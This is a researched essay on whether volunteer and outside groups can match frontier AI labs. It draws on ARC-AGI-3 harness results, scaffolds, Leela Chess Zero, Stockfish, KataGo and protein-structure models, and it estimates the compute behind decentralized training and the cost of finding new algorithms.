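In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol played the ARC-AGI-3 games so poorly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with summaries (compaction). The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to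 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, both ways in September. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the two features OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these three.

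| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with reasoning switched off than in the neutral harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW corrected its earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because the two scores came from different harnesses.

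A gap this wide shows that the surrounding software can matter as much as a new generation of model, but it doesn't strengthen the case for outside developers. OpenAI wrote these features and trained its models to work with them. Customers can switch them on but never see the private reasoning they preserve, so nobody outside the company could have built an equivalent. The features mostly stop the test from wiping the model's memory and add no new skill.

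### Whose capability a scaffold shows

A sceptic would say that Land discovered nothing about reasoning and only paid to query GPT-5.2 many times. His own records partly support this, since a right answer was already among the candidates for all but one of the grids his system solved. A scaffold's advantage also shrinks as models improve, as Land acknowledges. The contest entrants used similar techniques on much weaker models and scored far lower.

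Some scaffolds contain their makers' knowledge of the test rather than any ability. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 with a hand-built scaffold scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game that the scaffold's makers knew and 0% on one they didn't. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, therefore excludes scaffolds built for it or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Land tells the models in his prompts that they are solving an ARC puzzle, and he tuned the mix of requests on the public puzzles, so his system would probably fail Chollet's rule. It did carry over to puzzles it hadn't seen, where it scored three points lower, and to ARC-AGI-1, where it scored 94.5%, but there is no evidence that it works on anything else.

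However, labs get much of their own progress in the same way. ARC Prize cites a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Google's Deep Think used 138,000. People don't credit Deep Think's extra points to Gemini 3 Pro. If a long search counts as capability when Google runs it, it should count when Land does. Finding the one right answer among 29 is also part of solving a problem, and no single call to GPT-5.2 did that reliably.

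The objection is therefore weak as a point about definitions, since the combined system did what no earlier one had done, but it is much stronger as a point about who reaches a new capability first. Land's system needed a model that OpenAI had already finished and chosen to sell. It also did worse on the official test than it might have, because ARC Prize used a privacy setting for OpenAI's API that switches off the tools that let a model test its own code. A closed lab can run the same kind of search on a model it hasn't released, and can afford many more attempts. An outsider's scaffold can lead the public leaderboard for a few weeks, but it would be first overall only if the labs had not tried something similar on their own best models.

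## Chess, Go and protein structure, where open groups matched or passed a lab

Land's scaffold led its benchmark for nine days and needed a model that OpenAI had trained. In chess, open projects have led for years with networks they trained themselves, starting from a method that a closed lab had published. Go and protein structure have similar histories, though the evidence that open groups passed the lab is weaker there.

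### How AlphaZero learned to play

DeepMind, Google's AI lab, built AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program learned games by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. DeepMind published the method but never released the program.

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and returns a probability for each legal move and a prediction of who will win. The program uses both to search. It runs hundreds of playouts, each of which follows one line of moves a little further than before. At every step the playout takes the move c with the highest score:

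S(c) = V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average result the network predicts after that move, and P(c) is the probability the network gave the move before any search. N(c) is the number of playouts that have tried the move, and N is the total for all moves. The constant k controls how strongly the search favors moves it has tried less often.

Suppose 90 of 100 playouts have tried move A, which has an average of 0.6 and a probability of 80%. The other 10 have tried move B, which has an average of 0.4 and a probability of 20%. If k is 1.1, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.60, so the next playout follows A. If k is 5, A scores 1.04 and B scores 1.31, so the next playout follows B.

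Training then moves the network's move probabilities towards the share of playouts each move received, and its predicted result towards the actual result of the game. Search evaluates positions further ahead than the network does alone, so the network always has a slightly better player to imitate. This is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same network combined with search, and it needs no human games.

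### Leela Chess Zero

The programmer Gary Linscott announced Leela Chess Zero on 9 January 2018, five weeks after DeepMind's paper. The project aimed to follow DeepMind's papers but distribute the training, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chessformer* that playing the games takes by far the most computation, because each position typically requires hundreds of runs of the network. Volunteers' computers do this part for Leela. Each computer downloads the latest network, has it play games against itself and sends the records to a server, which trains the next network. By June 2025 the volunteers had contributed more than 2.5 billion games.

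Leela improved quickly. By late April 2018 it played at a rating of about 2700 on good hardware, according to Albert Silver's *Leela Chess Zero* (2018). Only a few dozen people in the world play that well. In a match of very fast games, grandmaster Andrew Tang scored 4 points out of 44 against an early Leela running on one consumer graphics card, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*.

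Passing the best programs took longer, partly because DeepMind had left details out of its original paper. According to the Leela Chess Zero blog, one of the crucial omissions was the parameter k. The project's second major training run set k to 5, which "had never really worked", and the team thought the value in the first run was too low. In December 2018 DeepMind published a fuller paper, with pseudocode for the training, according to the blog at the time. The volunteers adopted several details from it, and Leela became stronger and needed less computation to train.

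That winter Leela lost the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest for chess programs, to Stockfish by 50.5 to 49.5. In May 2019 Leela won the next final by 53.5 to 46.5, seventeen months after DeepMind's first paper.

Nobody can say exactly when Leela passed AlphaZero, because the two never played. Members of the project were arguing about it in January 2019 in the forum thread *Did 32585 outperform Alpha Zero at TCEC?* (2019), where one thought a direct match would be the best test but expected DeepMind to object. The two can be compared indirectly through Stockfish. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish 8, with three hours a side, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, according to the forum thread and *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018).

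Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If a player scores a fraction s of the available points, its lead is

d = 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

AlphaZero scored 57.45% against Stockfish, a lead of about 52 Elo points. In May 2019, Leela scored 53.5% against a version of Stockfish more than two years newer, a lead of about 24 points. If Stockfish had gained more than 28 points between those versions, Leela was the stronger program. Recent major versions of Stockfish have each gained over 40 points, so Leela had probably passed AlphaZero by May 2019. This estimate is rough because the two matches used different hardware and time limits.

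Later comparisons favour Leela more clearly. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) compared networks that play without any search. One of its networks, with 6 million weights, had a rating of 2105, compared with 1620 for AlphaZero's network, and used an eighth as much computation per move. Monroe and Chalmers have both trained networks for Leela, and they took AlphaZero's rating from a DeepMind paper. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by DeepMind researchers, also described a family of Leela's networks as state of the art.

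By then the volunteers were changing AlphaZero's design as well as copying it. AlphaZero's network processed the board in small neighbourhoods, which suits Go better than chess, where a bishop can act from one corner to the opposite one. Leela switched to a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with the 64 squares as its tokens. The usual ways of encoding position, such as RoPE, were a poor fit because they weaken attention between distant tokens. Monroe and colleagues instead let the network determine from each board position which squares should attend to which. In 2,000-game tests at each of three speeds, Leela was over 100 points stronger with the new network than with its older network of similar size. Versions of Leela with such networks have beaten Stockfish in a knockout cup and finished ahead of it in two other tournaments.

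### How Stockfish tests ideas and where its network came from

Stockfish, an open-source program, usually wins the longer matches. It evaluates each position quickly and roughly but searches more than 500 million a second on the best hardware.

Its contributors test proposed changes on Fishtest, a system that uses volunteers' computers to play the changed program against the current one. The project adopts a change if the games show that it helps. According to Monroe and colleagues, Fishtest uses thousands of processor cores and tests over 10,000 ideas a year.

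Most changes improve the engine very little, so testing them takes many games. In one 60,000-game test, the changed version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. It scored 63.0%, a gain of 92.8 Elo points, with an error of about 2 points either way. Halving the error takes four times as many games, so detecting a one-point gain can take hundreds of thousands. Few contributors could run that many alone, but the games are independent, so volunteers can divide them.

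The change in that test was NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" neural network that replaced handwritten rules for judging a position. Its first layer takes a long list of yes-or-no facts, such as "white knight on f3 with the white king on g1", and adds together the columns of weights for the true ones. About 30 are true at the start of a game. When the knight moves, one fact becomes false and another becomes true, so the program subtracts one column and adds another instead of adding up all 30 again. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

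Yu Nasu introduced NNUE in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and strong shogi programs combined it with a search based on Stockfish's code. In 2019 Hisayori Noda put it into Stockfish as a proof of concept. The archived wiki page *Stockfish NNUE* says he wanted to give something back to the Stockfish community. Stockfish adopted NNUE in 2020 and published the test result in *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*.

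Stockfish then began training on Leela's data. In 2021 a member of the Leela Chess Zero project came up with the idea of training an NNUE network on that data while looking for an April Fools' joke. Later that year the Stockfish team trained version 14 on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions of its own. The team called the freedom to combine the two collections "essential for the progress made". Version 18 drew on over 100 billion positions from Leela, according to the Stockfish team. Version 19, the latest, used hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network, and the team measured a further gain of up to 44 points.

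Stockfish plays better than its teacher because its small network runs fast enough to allow a far deeper search. Two volunteer projects combined their work to produce a program that plays better than any earlier one. This is a capability advance, and they have repeated it with almost every major release.

### KataGo

Volunteers also rebuilt DeepMind's Go program in a project called Leela Zero, which began in October 2017. Leela Chess Zero took its code from that project. Facebook built another copy, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 chips. KataGo then reached the same level with far less computation. It began as a one-person project by David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, and the firm paid for the first training run.

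*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo became stronger than ELF after 19 days of training on at most 28 V100 GPUs. That is about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF. AlphaZero's Go run took about 41 chip-years on Google's own chips. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF when both ran 1,600 playouts a move. Wu also found KataGo at least ten times more efficient than Leela Zero, though he could only roughly estimate how much computation Leela Zero used.

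Wu then trained versions with one improvement removed and measured how much longer each took to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | Saving in training time |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point of the board | 1.65 times |
| Letting the network take the whole board into account | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs, such as which stones an opponent can capture | 1.55 times |
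| Mixing quick and full searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 times |

Mixing quick and full searches gives a program more game results to learn from. Each game provides hundreds of moves but only one winner, so learning to predict winners takes many quickly played games, while learning good moves takes long searches. KataGo at first ran 600 playouts on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, an average of 225, and learned moves only from the full searches. With the same computation, it played 2.7 times as many games as it would have with 600 playouts on every move, while producing only a third fewer fully searched moves.

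Predicting ownership helps because losing a game doesn't by itself reveal where the network went wrong. If the network also has to predict who will own each point, the error shows up in the region it misjudged.

The six savings multiply to about 9, well short of the factor of 50. Wu suspects the short tests understated some of them, and he attributes part of the remaining gap to engineering.

Volunteers have since taken over much of the training, as they did for Leela. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that KataGo's networks had by then used over 15,000 chip-days of training, about 30 times as many as its first run, and called it the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo never played DeepMind's last Go program, so it is unknown which is stronger. The paper also describes an opponent that was trained to look for KataGo's weaknesses and defeated it.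 Superhuman strength in ordinary games therefore did not make KataGo reliable against every opponent.

Wu's methods are more clearly an advance than KataGo's rank is, but so far mainly within games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of training chess programs with little computation, treats KataGo as its closest precedent and warns that methods that save computation in Go may not do so in chess.

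### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or longer. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin at CASP14, a contest to predict shapes that the organisers had not yet made public. DeepMind had described only the outline of its method. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team still published its own method, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, about seven months after the contest and on the same day as DeepMind's full paper.

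RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. On a measure of how well predicted and real shapes overlap, it averaged about 80 out of 100 on the contest's proteins, against 90 for AlphaFold 2. The team trained it for four weeks on 64 V100 chips, which Epoch AI converts to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half its estimate for AlphaFold 2.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights with the paper but not the training code. OpenFold, which a group led from Columbia University released in 2022, supplied that code and a model trained from scratch that was about as accurate. This let other scientists retrain the system on their own data or change its design. OpenFold was valuable for spreading the capability, but it did not predict protein shapes better than AlphaFold 2.

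AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024. It also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs. At first, outsiders could use it only through a website that limited their use. Boltz-1, from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came out that November with weights that companies could use too, and its makers reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's. Start-ups and large companies built their own versions.

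The strongest example of an open group adding a new ability is Boltz-2, released in June 2025 and built with help from the drug company Recursion. It predicts how strongly a small molecule will bind to a protein, which matters a great deal in choosing drugs. AlphaFold 3 does not predict this. Boltz-2's developers say it approaches the accuracy of detailed physical simulations while running about a thousand times faster. Simulations could already estimate binding, so the advance is in speed, if the claim holds up outside the developers' own tests. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, keeps its best models private, so it may already have had an equally capable system.

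### Conditions for success, and whether language models meet them

Chess and Go give exact feedback automatically because the rules decide who won. Protein researchers have a free public archive of structures that laboratories worked out over decades. Language-model developers have something similar mainly for mathematics and code, and a task that takes an agent hours yields only one result at the end. It is also hard to measure language models precisely. The 60,000-game Fishtest result is accurate to about 0.3 percentage points, whereas one lucky answer on the 30-problem AIME exam raises a score by more than three points.

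The models in all these cases are small. Leela's strongest published network in the 2026 tests has 191 million weights, fewer than the smallest of Ai2's Olmicro models, so it fits on a gaming graphics card. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, and training costs differ just as widely.

| System | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|
| KataGo, first run | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| RoseTTAFold | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
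| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| KataGo, by 2022 | over 10²² FLOP |
| Leela Chess Zero, all games to June 2025 | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The figures for RoseTTAFold, AlphaFold 2 and R1 are Epoch AI's. Those for KataGo assume the same rate per chip as RoseTTAFold's. Leela's is a rough estimate that assumes 200 positions a game, 600 runs of the network per position and a network that needs as much computation to run as AlphaZero's, and it could be wrong by several times. On that estimate, seven years of volunteers' games used roughly an eighth as much computation as R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. Epoch AI's speculative guess for OpenAI's o1 is ten times its figure for R1.

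Volunteers could contribute to chess and Go because the work splits into separate games, which each computer can play on its own and report an hour late. Pretraining a language model is harder to split up because machines normally have to combine their gradients at every step before any of them can continue, and home internet connections are slow for that. Reinforcement learning for language models is closer to chess, since separate machines can generate attempts at a task, but each machine must be able to run the model. Training protein models didn't split into independent pieces either, but academic groups could still build them because a few dozen chips in one place were enough.

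DeepMind also stopped competing in chess and Go. AlphaZero has not improved since 2018, while volunteers have kept improving their own programs, so a saving like Wu's helped only the outsiders. Epoch AI points out that if a method helps both sides equally, a developer with a tenth of the compute is still at a tenfold disadvantage. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are still competing on language models and can adopt any method that outsiders publish. In protein structure, where DeepMind kept competing, open groups mostly followed each new AlphaFold some months later.

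Open groups could follow DeepMind because it published its methods, even if late and incompletely. Leela's developers struggled over one missing number until the fuller paper appeared. Reproducing a modern language model involves many more such numbers, and closed labs keep most of them private.

Formal mathematics is probably the language model task most like chess. A program can check a proof exactly, and separate machines can search for proofs independently. But the strongest models for finding proofs are large, and the closed labs are still working on mathematics.

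## The computing power that frontier work needs and volunteers can pool

DeepSeek-R1 used far more computation than all of Leela's games, but it was still a small run by the standards of the largest companies. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest training runs using computing power pooled over the internet took up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much, which implies around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

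### What frontier work costs

The largest sites can already train models bigger than Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can do about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second, or 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. xAI's Colossus site drew 350 megawatts in 2025 and OpenAI's site in Abilene drew 240, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Both companies planned to pass 1,000 megawatts, about as much as the world's largest aluminium smelters use. A site of that size costs roughly $30 billion.

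Open-weight labs also work at a far larger scale than volunteers. The Chinese company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, using more than 50,000 chips and 35 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*.

Experiments use more computing power than the final training run. Lambert cites an 80% share for research, which means a final run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP comes with another 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of experiments. A group that matched only the final run would have a fifth of the computing power it needed. One of the studies behind the 80% figure covers Ai2's Olmo 3, so the pattern isn't limited to closed labs.

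Reading what others publish lets outsiders avoid some of this cost, but probably not most of it. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai, which can read every public paper, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined.

### Why home connections are too slow for ordinary training

In data parallelism, the usual way of dividing the work, every machine holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the text and must exchange gradients with the others after each step.

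The gradients are as large as the model. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, has 671 billion weights, so at 32 bits each, a machine must send and receive a total of about 43 trillion bits per step. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits per second. Epoch AI calculates that one exchange would take about eight days at that speed, and DeepSeek's 235,000 steps would take 5,000 years. Data centers avoid this delay with links that carry up to 3.2 trillion bits per second.

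Machines also fail during training. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that Meta's largest Llama 3 run, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta owned the chips, so it could replace a broken one and restart from a saved copy of the model. Home users switch their computers off without warning, and in an ordinary run each departure would stop everyone else's work.

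### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

The main remedy came from a company. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, all at Google DeepMind, let each machine train alone for many steps between exchanges. A round has four stages:

1. Every machine starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Machine i takes H ordinary training steps on its own text and arrives at weights θᵢ.
3. It computes the difference Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, and the machines average their differences to get Δ.
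4. Each machine goes back to θ and applies Δ with a second, "outer" optimizer.

The simplest outer update is θ ← θ − αΔ, where α is a step size. If one weight starts at 1.00 and two machines move it to 1.06 and 1.02, the differences are −0.06 and −0.02. Their average, Δ, is −0.04, so with α = 1 the shared weight becomes 1.04. DiLoCo adds momentum, so the weight moves further when earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. This repeated averaging is much like repeated model merging. It probably works for the same reason, because copies that start from the same weights and train briefly stay close enough to average.

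With eight machines, DiLoCo did as well as ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. Later methods also shrink each update. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe one called SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes:

sent = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ))

e ← βe + Δ − sent

Top-k keeps the 64 largest entries in each block of 4,096, and Q rounds each one to 2 bits. Whatever a machine doesn't send stays in the error memory e, and 95% of it carries over to the next round (β = 0.95). A small change that keeps recurring therefore builds up until it is large enough to send. Each kept entry also needs 12 bits to record its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the original 131,072.

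This example assumes a model with 10 billion weights, a 60-megabit connection, and a machine with eight H100 chips that needs 38 minutes for 100 steps. The last row assumes 20 machines, each of which uploads its own update and downloads the other 19.

| Method | Data per machine per 100 steps | Time spent on exchanges | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, exchange at every step | 8,000 GB | 12 days | 0.2% |
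| One exchange per 100 steps | 80 GB | 3 hours | 18% |
| The same, with 8-bit numbers | 20 GB | 44 minutes | 46% |
| The same, with SparseLoCo's compression | 5.5 GB | 12 minutes | 76% |

Faster connections improve all of these figures. Downloading from every other machine, however, means that the last row gets worse as more machines join.

Training with DiLoCo also makes less progress per operation as the number of machines grows. Epoch AI takes its estimate from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), in which going from one machine to eight reduced quality about as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 machines would need about six times the compute of a single data center to reach the same quality. Nobody has tested DiLoCo anywhere near that scale.

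### What pooled runs have produced

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in the autumn of 2024 on machines supplied by thirty companies and individuals. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes a 42-day run on up to 14 machines, with 112 H100 chips in all, across three continents. The machines exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps, and the run spent 83% of its time training when they were spread around the world. When four of twelve machines dropped out at once, the team had to go back to a saved copy of the model.

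Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. Anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-center chips could join and earn rewards through a cryptocurrency network. At least 70 participants took part overall, with at most 20 contributing to each round. A validator program checked whether each update lowered the model's loss. It penalised participants whose updates helped more on random text than on their assigned text, which is a sign of copying.

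Lidin and colleagues tested several base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, without showing them any worked examples. The compute figures below use the standard approximation of six operations per weight per token.

| Model | Date | Weights | Training tokens | Compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 32.7% |
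| Consilience, from Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, from Meta's data centers | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ FLOP | 65.6% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so Consilience showed no knowledge on this test and INTELLECT-1 showed little. Covenant-72B is a real improvement, and it matched Llama 2 with about half the training tokens. But Llama 2 was 32 months old by then and had been behind the frontier even when it was new. Covenant's fine-tuned chat version scored 63.9% on school arithmetic, compared with 79.0% for K2-Chat, a similar model trained on a conventional cluster.

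Lidin and colleagues report an average exchange time of 70 seconds for the Covenant run, assuming that each participant could upload at 110 megabits per second and download at 500. At those speeds, however, uploading one compressed update of about 2 GB would take over two minutes, and downloading 19 others would take ten. The participants probably had faster connections, which would make the run weaker evidence about ordinary internet links.

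Pluralis-8B, from the start-up Pluralis Research, came closer to using the hardware people have at home. It has 8.6 billion weights. In 2026, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained it on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Pluralis cut the model into seven consecutive stages, and each card held one. A batch of text passed from card to card over the internet, and the error signals came back the same way. This method, pipeline parallelism, normally sends far too much data for internet connections, so Pluralis compressed what passed between stages about a hundredfold. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, so larger models spend a smaller share of their time on communication.

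Machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times without stopping it. Avraham and colleagues report that the run reached 63% of the efficiency of H100 chips in one place and a loss close to that of a centralized reference run. Pluralis still ran the services that admitted contributors and saved copies of the model. Decentralized training doesn't guarantee an open model, since Pluralis hopes to keep the weights of future models inside the network so that no participant can extract them.

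Prime Intellect also pooled machines for reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread out. For INTELLECT-2, volunteers' machines downloaded the current model, answered questions and sent back the results, while a trusted central cluster did the training. Answers from a slightly outdated model are still useful, so nobody had to wait the 14 minutes it took to distribute new weights. To keep volunteers from running a smaller model, the software recorded traces of each calculation, which a checker could verify much faster than the answer had taken to write. The software also assigned the questions so that volunteers couldn't pick easy ones.

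The volunteers did about four times as much computation as the central cluster, but the gains were small. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes further training of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already trained extensively. After two weeks, the model's score had risen from 76.6% to 78.8% on the AIME 2024 exam and from 66.1% to 67.8% on recent programming problems, but its score for following instructions had fallen by two points. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

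### How many home computers a frontier run would need

Pluralis-8B gives a measured efficiency for mostly consumer hardware. The pooled cards had a combined peak of about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and did about 9 × 10¹⁵ useful ones, or 22%. A strong gaming card such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 peaks at about 8 × 10¹³, so at the same efficiency it would contribute 1.7 × 10¹³. The number of cards needed to finish a run in 100 days is then:

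| Target | Compute | Cards running day and night | Cards running eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 27,000 | 80,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3 million | 10 million |
| 100 days at a site like Fairwater | 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 17 million | 52 million |

These totals leave out the experiments and any loss of quality from using so many machines. The sixfold penalty for 10,000 machines would raise the Grok 4 figure to 20 million cards running around the clock. An R1-sized run looks achievable for a large volunteer project, but matching Grok 4 would take a campaign about 10,000 times the size of Pluralis's.

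Epoch AI compares pooled training with Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate how proteins move, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Running at that rate for 100 days would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. This estimate counts all of the peak as useful work. If only 22% were useful, as with Pluralis, the total would be closer to the scale of R1. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, enough money to pay for a gigawatt site. Mining chips can't train language models, so Bitcoin shows only how much people will invest when they expect to be paid.

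The world has enough suitable chips. Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, and even one of the largest sites has under 2%. Many of these chips probably sit idle for long periods, but their owners would have to lend them to the same project at the same time.

### Whether pooled runs are catching up

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest pooled training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. Pooled runs are 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4's, so at that rate they would match it in about 2.3 years, or spring 2028. By then frontier runs would have grown another 40-fold. If both trends held, Epoch AI calculates that pooled runs would catch up with the frontier after five and a half years, in 2031.

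Pooled runs are unlikely to catch up with frontier runs, because a pooled network can attract only a limited number of machines. From two precedents, Epoch AI estimates that pooled runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000. It expects this to sustain the current pace for three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three. Pooled runs would then reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while frontier runs, if still growing fivefold a year, would be about 16 times larger. Epoch AI also concludes that pooled training probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

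Compute in recent runs appears to have grown more slowly than the trend. It rose eightfold in the 16 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or nearly fivefold a year. Frontier compute grows at about the same pace, so the gap would never close at that rate, although two runs by different groups are too few to establish a trend. Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B and the largest one active, may also be smaller than it seemed. Epoch AI credited it with 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, one 300th of a frontier site's rate. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report give a figure of about 8 × 10¹⁶, which would make the gap nearly 4,000-fold.

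Bandwidth no longer seems to be the main limit. Epoch AI calculated that stronger compression would let INTELLECT-1's method train a model eight times larger, and Covenant's model was seven times larger than INTELLECT-1. Developers normally increase the training text in proportion to model size, which would have taken about 50 times INTELLECT-1's compute, but Covenant used only 10% more text.

Big companies can use the same techniques. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from a single company spreading one run across several of its own sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10,000-megawatt run divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. It expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first, but if they run short of power in one place, DiLoCo will help them too.

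### Whether new algorithms need the same resources

Pooled networks have far less compute than a frontier training run needs, but finding a better training method may take much less than such a run. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to measure how much in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations behind the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

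| Innovation | Experiments | Hardware, in operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer, the design of nearly all language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 8.5 × 10¹³ |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | not given |
| FlashAttention | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training data structures among chips | negligible | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

Barnett examined whether governments could slow progress by limiting compute. He found that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. ZeRO shows why he considered both total compute and the number of chips. It gives the same mathematical result as ordinary training, so its developers didn't have to train a whole model to test it, but they needed many chips at once to see whether it ran well.

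Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed grew about twofold. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, twice what Covenant-72B used, on around 1,000 H100s. These figures leave out a lot, because papers seldom report failed experiments and other groups often do the large-scale testing later. Barnett could also count only methods that open models use, and he left out reinforcement learning.

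Epoch AI is less hopeful about small groups and sees no reason to expect smaller labs to innovate faster. Developers have to test whether an idea still works at scale, and some ideas, such as the transformer, help more as models grow. OpenAI and Google, which have the most compute, developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI grants that scarcity can encourage efficiency and that a company with smaller runs loses less when a risky idea fails. It cites DeepSeek's GRPO as an example of a good idea from a lab with less compute.

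The two views are compatible, because Barnett mostly measures the compute needed to propose an idea, and Epoch AI is concerned with the compute needed to find out which ideas work on large models. Muon needed compute for both. The volunteers who developed it used eight H100s, which is Barnett's limit, and the record run that introduced it could have used at most about 10¹⁹ FLOP, even at peak speed. Other companies were not convinced until Moonshot trained Moonlight with about 10²³ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much.

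Muon shows that a volunteer group can make a discovery without frontier compute if someone else pays for the large test. It doesn't show how often small experiments lead to such discoveries, because people remember Muon for having worked, and nobody has counted the optimizers that looked as good on a tiny model but failed on a large one.

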